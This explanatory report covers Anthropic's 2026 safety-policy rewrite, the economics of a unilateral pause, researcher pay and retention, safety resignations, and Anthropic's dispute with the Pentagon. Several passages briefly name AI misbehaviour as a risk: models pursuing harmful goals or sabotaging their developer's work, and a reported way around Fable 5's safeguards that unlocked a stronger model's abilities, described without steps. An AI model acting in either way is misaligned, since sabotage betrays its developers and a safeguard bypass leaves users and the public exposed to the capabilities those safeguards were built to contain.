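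Anthropic has met its early roadmap goals. By April it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how long it should keep users' data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) adds that in October the company completed a system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. The goal was to find at least as many serious weaknesses as outsiders had found in return for rewards, and Anthropic judged the comparison itself. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

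### Why Anthropic said the old policy no longer worked

In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be blurred. The company had expected to reach a clear point at which a model became dangerous, and to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models were available before such studies could finish.

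Anthropic's second reason is that governments did not impose similar rules on everyone, as it had hoped they would by the time safeguards became very expensive. It says they gave priority to competitiveness and growth instead. The third reason is that one company may be unable to put the higher safeguards in place alone. RAND regards its strictest security level, designed to withstand the most capable state attackers, as currently out of reach without help from national security agencies.

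Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the old policy's next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that it came to the same thing. He thought that would be a mistake. He also worried about the policy's effect on Anthropic's judgement, because staff who knew that a finding of danger would stop the company had a reason not to find any.

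There is some evidence that this pressure was already building. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on that risk voluntarily, so it was not simply avoiding the work. Version 3.0 then removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

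### When one company's pause would reduce the risk

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine a shorter explanation, which Futurism quotes. He said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic goes further, arguing that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

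Whether that is true depends on how much of the danger comes from Anthropic and what its rivals do when it stops. In an invented example, Anthropic's models have a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and those of each of two rivals have a chance *b*. If the three are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)²

With *a* at 2 percent and *b* at 4 percent, the total is 9.7 percent. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.8 percent. But if the rivals become less careful without Anthropic's research and example, and each one's risk rises to 5 percent, the pause achieves nothing. So even a fairly small influence by Anthropic on its rivals would justify Kaplan's view.

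The old promise, however, applied when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. The case for continuing is weakest then, because Anthropic's share of the danger would be unusually large. If *a* is 10 percent instead, a pause cuts the total risk from 17.1 to 7.8 percent. Each rival's risk would have to more than double, to 8.9 percent, to cancel that benefit.

Kaplan's argument also depends on the kind of danger. It is strong when someone wants help with a weapon and a rival offers an equally capable model with weaker filters, because that person loses little if Claude is unavailable. It is weaker when Claude is clearly the most capable model, because there is no substitute. It is also weaker if the danger is that Anthropic's own models will sabotage its work or that a hostile state will steal them, because a pause can reduce those dangers however fast other companies are moving. Version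 3.0 deals with the case where Anthropic leads, but nothing would oblige the company to stop if it had a model with dangerous goals while a rival was close behind.

A company that pauses for a few weeks also loses much less influence than one that pauses for several years. Karnofsky objects mainly to the long pause that effective security against state attackers would require. Even a long pause may help, since in Gan's model one company nearly stopping reduced risk about a quarter as much as a common rule did.

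Williams and Freund also note that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and might have pushed governments and competitors to act together. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. Karnofsky doubted that a dramatic gesture would change much, because he had seen so little political appetite for slowing down. Neither view had been tested, since no frontier company had ever paused under such a policy.

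### Whether it had been a commitment at all

Much of the anger in February was about what Anthropic had let people believe. The critic who had asked about the frontier says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had defended such policies in an October 2023 essay called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. Some people say they made career decisions because of the promise. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, had understood it to mean that if Anthropic could not control its systems, "they would stop building them", according to the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

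Anthropic's defenders reply that the conditions were always public. The policy contained an exception, and Anthropic could amend it at any time with its board's approval. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal, and his earlier essays had recommended an exception for reckless competitors. Hubinger says he had always tied the idea to governments turning such policies into law, which he now thinks extremely unlikely. Karnofsky nevertheless accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression.

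The exception does not fully resolve the critics' objection. To use it, Anthropic would have had to find that a particular competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then press the government to act. Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 3.0 before any of this had happened, and by its own account the situation in which pausing alone would backfire "has not yet arisen".

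A promise that a company can cancel when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection. Outsiders need the promise most when the company's leaders have come to think that keeping it would be wrong, and those leaders can change the policy. The RSP did constrain Anthropic while it lasted, since the company built safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected. It worked as a deadline that staff could meet, but Anthropic didn't let it force a pause lasting years.

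Critics also pointed to the timing. On 12 February, twelve days before the change, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. There is no evidence that investors asked for the new policy, and they had already committed their money. But at that valuation Anthropic has much more to lose from a long pause than it had in 2023, and it will need to raise money again. The policy change also came in the same week as the Defense Department's ultimatum over military use of Claude. Anthropic had set at least one of the new roadmap goals by 19 February, so it was already preparing the change before that week.

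Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it could not build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and invoke the exception, which would tempt it to play down how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

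They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of capability. Neither promise would depend on what competitors did. They added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it had. They feared that companies that had copied the RSP would now weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. OpenAI had already added an exception to its framework in April 2025 for cases where competitors act recklessly.

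By November 2026 Amodei was asking for legislation that would limit the speed of AI development. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is close to the original promise, but without thresholds, tests or anyone outside the company to decide when it applies. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would notice that he was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country and company.

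Anthropic has nevertheless shown that it can wait without a rule forcing it to. In the same essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he said that no particular safety problem prompted the six-week delay and described the delays as costly.

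## Competition for researchers: Meta's offers of 2025 and Safe Superintelligence

A company that delays a model, as Anthropic did in late 2026, won't necessarily lose its researchers if good researchers prefer a responsible employer, as Holden Karnofsky believes they do. In summer 2025, Meta tested that preference by offering a few researchers at rival companies more than $100 million each.

### Meta's offers and how its rivals responded

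Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers when they came out in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then began recruiting in person for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the group. On 30 June Zuckerberg named eleven more recruits in a memo to his staff. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. He introduced them mostly by the models they had helped build, so Meta was evidently paying for capability.

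The best-known pay figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, that only a few senior leaders could get offers of that size, and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received $100 million to sign. Altman had a reason to make people who left look greedy, and Bosworth had to calm Meta employees who earned far less.

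Journalists reported other figures from people who knew of the offers. According to Bloomberg, Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's AI models, received a package worth more than $200 million over several years. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported the largest figure, saying that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines Lab, could have earned up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta in October. None of the contracts is public, and the totals include shares whose value can change.

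Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded by telling staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was adjusting pay. In August, according to The Verge, OpenAI awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and OpenAI spread the payments over two years to encourage people to stay.

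Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025 that Anthropic assigns employees to pay levels and does not negotiate individually. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had picked that person. Anthropic's rising value made it easier to refuse. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Allowing for new shares sold in between, a $1 million holding would have grown to roughly $5 million in those eleven months.

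Meta's money did not hold everyone either. Wired reported that at least two recruits went back to OpenAI after less than a month.

### Who stays and who leaves

The most widely quoted figures on staff movement come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through sources such as online profiles. It published them shortly before Meta's campaign. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more recent figures from Zeki, which collects data on technical talent. These figures cover researchers and advanced engineers.

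| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | People who joined for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2, down from about 12 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Zeki's DeepMind figure is the latest available, while those for the other companies are for 2025.

Anthropic comes first on both measures, but its lead over DeepMind in retention is only two percentage points. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the retention figure covers people the companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic was then a small company with no product on sale, and many of its recruits presumably came for its mission. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the much larger number who joined after Claude became a commercial success. Contracts can also keep people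 from leaving. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete agreements as well as very high pay, and DeepMind has reportedly kept some British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. If these ratios compare the number of moves, they partly reflect the size of the companies. For example, if OpenAI had 1,000 engineers and Anthropic had 250, and 4 percent of OpenAI's engineers moved to Anthropic while 2 percent of Anthropic's moved to OpenAI, 40 people would go one way and five the other. The ratio would be eight to one, although an engineer at OpenAI would be only twice as likely to move. SignalFire expected some imbalance, because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind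 had a large staff with long service, but it found the scale striking.

Zeki's ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies with 1,000 employees each lose 50 people in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other 150, their ratios are 22 to one and three to one, even though the same share of staff left each company. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from twelve to two could mean that more people left, that the company hired fewer, or both.

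The choice of measure can change which company looks best. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) describes another SignalFire report, on engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing fastest, but their small staffs and short histories made retention hard to judge, and Meta came out best overall. Two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left.

### Whether a reputation for caution attracts staff

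Some researchers chose Anthropic because it seemed more careful. Jan Leike went there after criticizing OpenAI's priorities. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI in 2026 partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. People who turned down much larger offers from Meta may have had the same motive.

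But caution cannot explain most of the movement. Zeki found that 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic and 21 percent went to Meta. Meta has no comparable reputation for caution and had mainly offered money and a chance to build new models. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks among Anthropic's main sources of recruits. Engineers from those companies may care about AI risk, but they did not leave a less careful frontier company to join Anthropic.

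Limiting publication is a form of caution that may also drive researchers away. DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on what its staff could publish, and Zeki's researchers think these rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions. Scientists who build their careers on publications have a reason to go elsewhere if their employer follows Karnofsky's advice to publish fewer breakthroughs, whether it does so to slow the race or to protect its trade secrets.

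The best evidence would come from comparing job offers, but nobody has published such a comparison. If researchers regularly accepted less from Anthropic than they expected to earn elsewhere, the difference would measure what its reputation was worth to them. The comparison would also need to include the expected value of their shares, since a modest salary at a company whose value is rising sixfold may not be a sacrifice.

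### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They planned to make a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people. Their launch statement said this would keep the company "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says SSI intended to release nothing until it had built that AI.

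Investors had little to judge SSI by except its founders' reputations. They valued it at $5 billion in September 2024, when it raised $1 billion. By spring 2025 it was raising about $2 billion more at a valuation of at least $30 billion, or about $1.5 billion for each of its roughly 20 employees. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", but he did not explain publicly what it was. SSI discouraged employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to lock their phones in a box that blocks radio signals.

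In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that a company without customers can use all its computing power for research. He said larger rivals spent much of their money on serving users and selling products, so their advantage in research was smaller than their budgets suggested.

SSI had no customers, but larger companies still wanted its staff. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross left at the end of June to join Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. Sutskever later told Patel that Gross had, in a sense, accepted the offer and gained money he could use soon, whereas SSI's owners had shares in a company with no revenue. He added that nobody else at SSI had gone to Meta.

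In the same interview, Sutskever sounded less certain that SSI should sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. He still saw an advantage in staying out of what he called the rat race, because a company in the market has to make difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan, either because superintelligence could take a long time or because the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. He argued that people find it hard to imagine such systems from essays and would take the danger more seriously once they could try them. He expected even a company that aimed straight for superintelligence to release it gradually.

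SSI also needed more computing power. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in the company, which planned to increase its compute tenfold within twelve months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). The deal also gave SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price, but The Information reported that it was several billion dollars, according to the Russian news site The Insider. That fits the rise in SSI's total funding from a little over $3 billion before the deal to $7 billion by late August. Nvidia earns money when AI companies expand, so it is unlikely to want SSI to grow slowly.

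By then SSI had more than 50 employees, and its investors were reportedly pressing for a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report, collects that month's rumours. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of SSI, called an unnamed model he had just tried the most important release of the year. Others guessed it was SSI's. As far as is publicly known, SSI had still not released a model by late November.

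SSI therefore spent more than two years without quarterly sales targets, customers or product launches, but it still depended on investors. A company with revenue can use it to pay for part of a delay, while SSI can only spend what investors have given it or ask them for more. An early release would satisfy those investors and fit Sutskever's safety argument for gradual release. Karnofsky's test is whether a purely commercial company would have made the same decision, and by that test an early release would be weak evidence of caution.

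Outsiders cannot judge SSI's safety work because the company has published no research and offers no model they can test. Its founders may be taking great care, but investors and the public have only the founders' statements to rely on.

### How shares affect a researcher's judgement

Frontier AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which employees earn gradually. Shares an employee has earned are vested, and those that depend on further work are unvested. Many companies set a cliff, a minimum period before any shares vest. Anthropic's cliff was six months when Coxon worked there.

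Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. After two years, the share price has doubled. She owns half the shares, now worth $4 million, and would lose the other half, also worth $4 million, if she resigned. If a long safety delay would cut the share price by a quarter, it would cost her $2 million across her vested and unvested shares.

The company then arranges a tender offer, and she sells her vested shares. A delay would now cost her only $1 million, because her cash no longer depends on the share price. She would still give up $4 million by leaving, but she could live without a salary for years and might take a lower-paid job in research or government. Selling shares therefore reduces the money she could lose by arguing for caution and makes it easier for her to resign. Companies commonly grant more shares before the old ones have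 vested, so an employee who stays still has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

Vested shares can still worry people who cannot sell them. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company that sells training data. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho held about $700,000 in shares, a large part of his wealth, which he could not sell until some time after OpenAI's stock market listing. Ho found this stressful, though he suspected most of his former colleagues did not think about it much.

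Ho nevertheless said publicly that frontier companies were overvalued, and advised colleagues to sell when they could. His shares would lose value if investors agreed with him, but one former employee's comments are unlikely to change OpenAI's valuation much, so he risked less than the size of his holding suggests. A senior researcher who can persuade managers to delay a major release can affect the value of her own shares much more.

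Employees can also give their shares away. In November 2025, OpenAI began letting current and former staff donate eligible shares to charity, after frustrating them for years by not allowing it (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*). Someone who has promised shares to charity may still want them to be worth as much as possible, but no longer gains personally from a higher price.

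### Resignations over safety in 2026

Several people left frontier companies in early 2026 and publicly explained why. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned colleagues that the world was in peril and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month because it had started testing advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's agreement with the Defense Department.

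Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew far more attention. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

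Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so it is hard to explain his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. Mills notes that other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably with vested shares. However, Coxon still held shares in OpenAI and had earned a salary in the industry for three years. He has not disclosed what the OpenAI shares are worth, so it is unclear how much of his wealth he gave up.

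He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, he compared his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but expected nobody else to act responsibly, and concluded that they had to get there first. This reasoning is close to Karnofsky's argument for a successful, careful AI project, which Coxon considered an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

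Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger still worked on the problem and knew the company's current research, which a person who resigns can no longer follow. His reply also shows that an employee could criticise Anthropic strongly without first resigning.

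By November Coxon doubted that he had been right to leave. At a Stanford event described in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. The political scientist Robert Reich asked why he kept his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money and would give it away if he thought that would change anything. By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

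### When staff can hold a company back

At Stanford, Coxon also claimed that frontier companies talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent mass resignations. He cannot know every executive's motives, and Anthropic did delay a model that month. But if he is even partly right, employees already have some power over what the companies say. They would have more if managers believed people would leave.

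A single resignation has little direct effect, as Coxon acknowledged of his own, whereas a threat of mass resignation brought Altman back in 2023. Employees can object together without losing their shares by signing an open letter, as they did in July 2026, but managers may doubt that they would go further.

Success in recruiting also makes individual employees easier to replace. Anthropic added 22 researchers and advanced engineers in 2025 for each one who left. A reputation for caution attracts applicants, who can replace people who resign because the company is not cautious enough. If newcomers care more about the shares or the technology than about safety, the staff will become less willing to accept a delay, even if every early employee stays.

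Meta's offers suggest that its managers considered a small number of people almost irreplaceable. If those people wanted longer testing, they could demand it as easily as they demanded money. But Meta paid for skills that make models more capable, and safety specialists whose work does not improve the next product have much less bargaining power. Losing researchers like Coxon, who helped with pretraining, hurts a company more, especially if several leave together.

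If most safety-minded people followed Karnofsky's advice and joined the most responsible company, they would have more influence there, but less careful companies would have fewer employees who might refuse to go along with management. Even at the responsible company, their influence depends on disagreeing with management when it matters. Employees who joined because they trust the leaders may be slow to threaten them, and can come to share the leaders' view that the company must stay ahead.

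This source of restraint may weaken as AI gets better at research. If a company's models could replace its researchers, the company could continue its work after a mass resignation. Its employees would then lose most of their power to stop it just as its models became most dangerous.

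## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon: the price of refusing a customer

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, when it could have ended the contract and bought another company's model. The label threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth.

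### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

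In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

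Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), giving a different reason for each limit. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to power them. The department had not accepted his offer to work together on making it more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance even where it is legal, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

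### The designation and the two court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His order would have barred even a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

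The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower. It barred the company from supplying products or services for national security systems. A department memo the next day ordered staff to remove Claude from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to its contractors' work. Talks had not quite ended by the morning of 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

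Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Kind of risk it covers | an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | any person might deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of covered technology |
| Early decision | Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and this designation on 26 March | the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend this designation |
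| Main ruling | for Anthropic, 27 August | for the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Michael's memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". It also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But the company had no access to models it had delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

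In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of what the company had said. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

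On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

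### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company will provide the models only through the cloud and not install them on devices in the field, where they might control lethal weapons. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and can update them. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

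Anthropic wrote its limits into the contract but could not see what the military asked Claude or shut down a model after delivery. OpenAI accepted the clause allowing every lawful purpose and kept some technical control. OpenAI's approach may work better against a user who ignores the contract. But Amodei was worried about surveillance that is already legal, which the clause does not rule out. OpenAI's filters might block it, but the department could then complain, as it did about Claude, that a supplier was preventing lawful work.

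In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, but at least one of its own senior employees, Caitlin Kalinowski, objected too and resigned.

### Whether the export restrictions were part of the dispute

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed permission before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released earlier that month, is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. The department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

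Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's designation, and writes that the government never explained them. However, Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government gave a specific reason. It said a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

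The export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model appear to have been a separate dispute. A different department imposed them, and it lifted them while the Pentagon lawsuits continued. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic first had to satisfy officials about the safeguards and agree to work with the government on standards for future models. The government also pressed OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

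Officials gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI. Bad relations may have made them less patient with Anthropic, but the difference could also be because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not.

### What the refusal cost and what it brought in

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which the company put at $14 billion when it announced a funding round in February. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, probably more than the Pentagon contract would have paid in total.

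The designation put much larger sums at risk. Anthropic told the court that if the full ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic was asking the court for help, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Its estimate was also based on the broadest version of the ban, which Lin blocked after four weeks. The appeals court called the financial risk "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

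The confirmed losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and some investors raised similar concerns. Contractors also had to rebuild products that used Claude. Anthropic's legal costs are not public, but even two expensive lawsuits would cost little compared with billions in lost sales.

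The refusal also won Anthropic new users. The press reported that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. A download ranking doesn't measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for a subscription.

The effect on recruitment is even harder to measure. The day before the deadline, more than 100 Google employees asked their company to set similar limits on military use of its models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In the California case, 38 people working at major AI companies filed a brief criticising the government's actions. Anthropic would like to hire people like these, but nobody has counted how many joined the company because of the dispute.

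Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion by the end of June. The designation therefore did not drive investors away, but this doesn't show that Anthropic gained more from the refusal than it lost. Its valuation was already rising fast before the dispute, and in April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. Anthropic would probably have grown quickly anyway, and might have grown faster without the designation.

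Amodei knew about the larger threat when he refused, because Hegseth had described it two days earlier. Scientific American reported that a senior official had also told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price". The refusal is therefore much better evidence of principle than it would be if only $200 million had been at risk. Still, Anthropic may have expected to win in court, and if it had given in, it could have lost employees who had joined because of its principles.

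### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a private company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this account, the department objected to a company deciding whether it could do these things.

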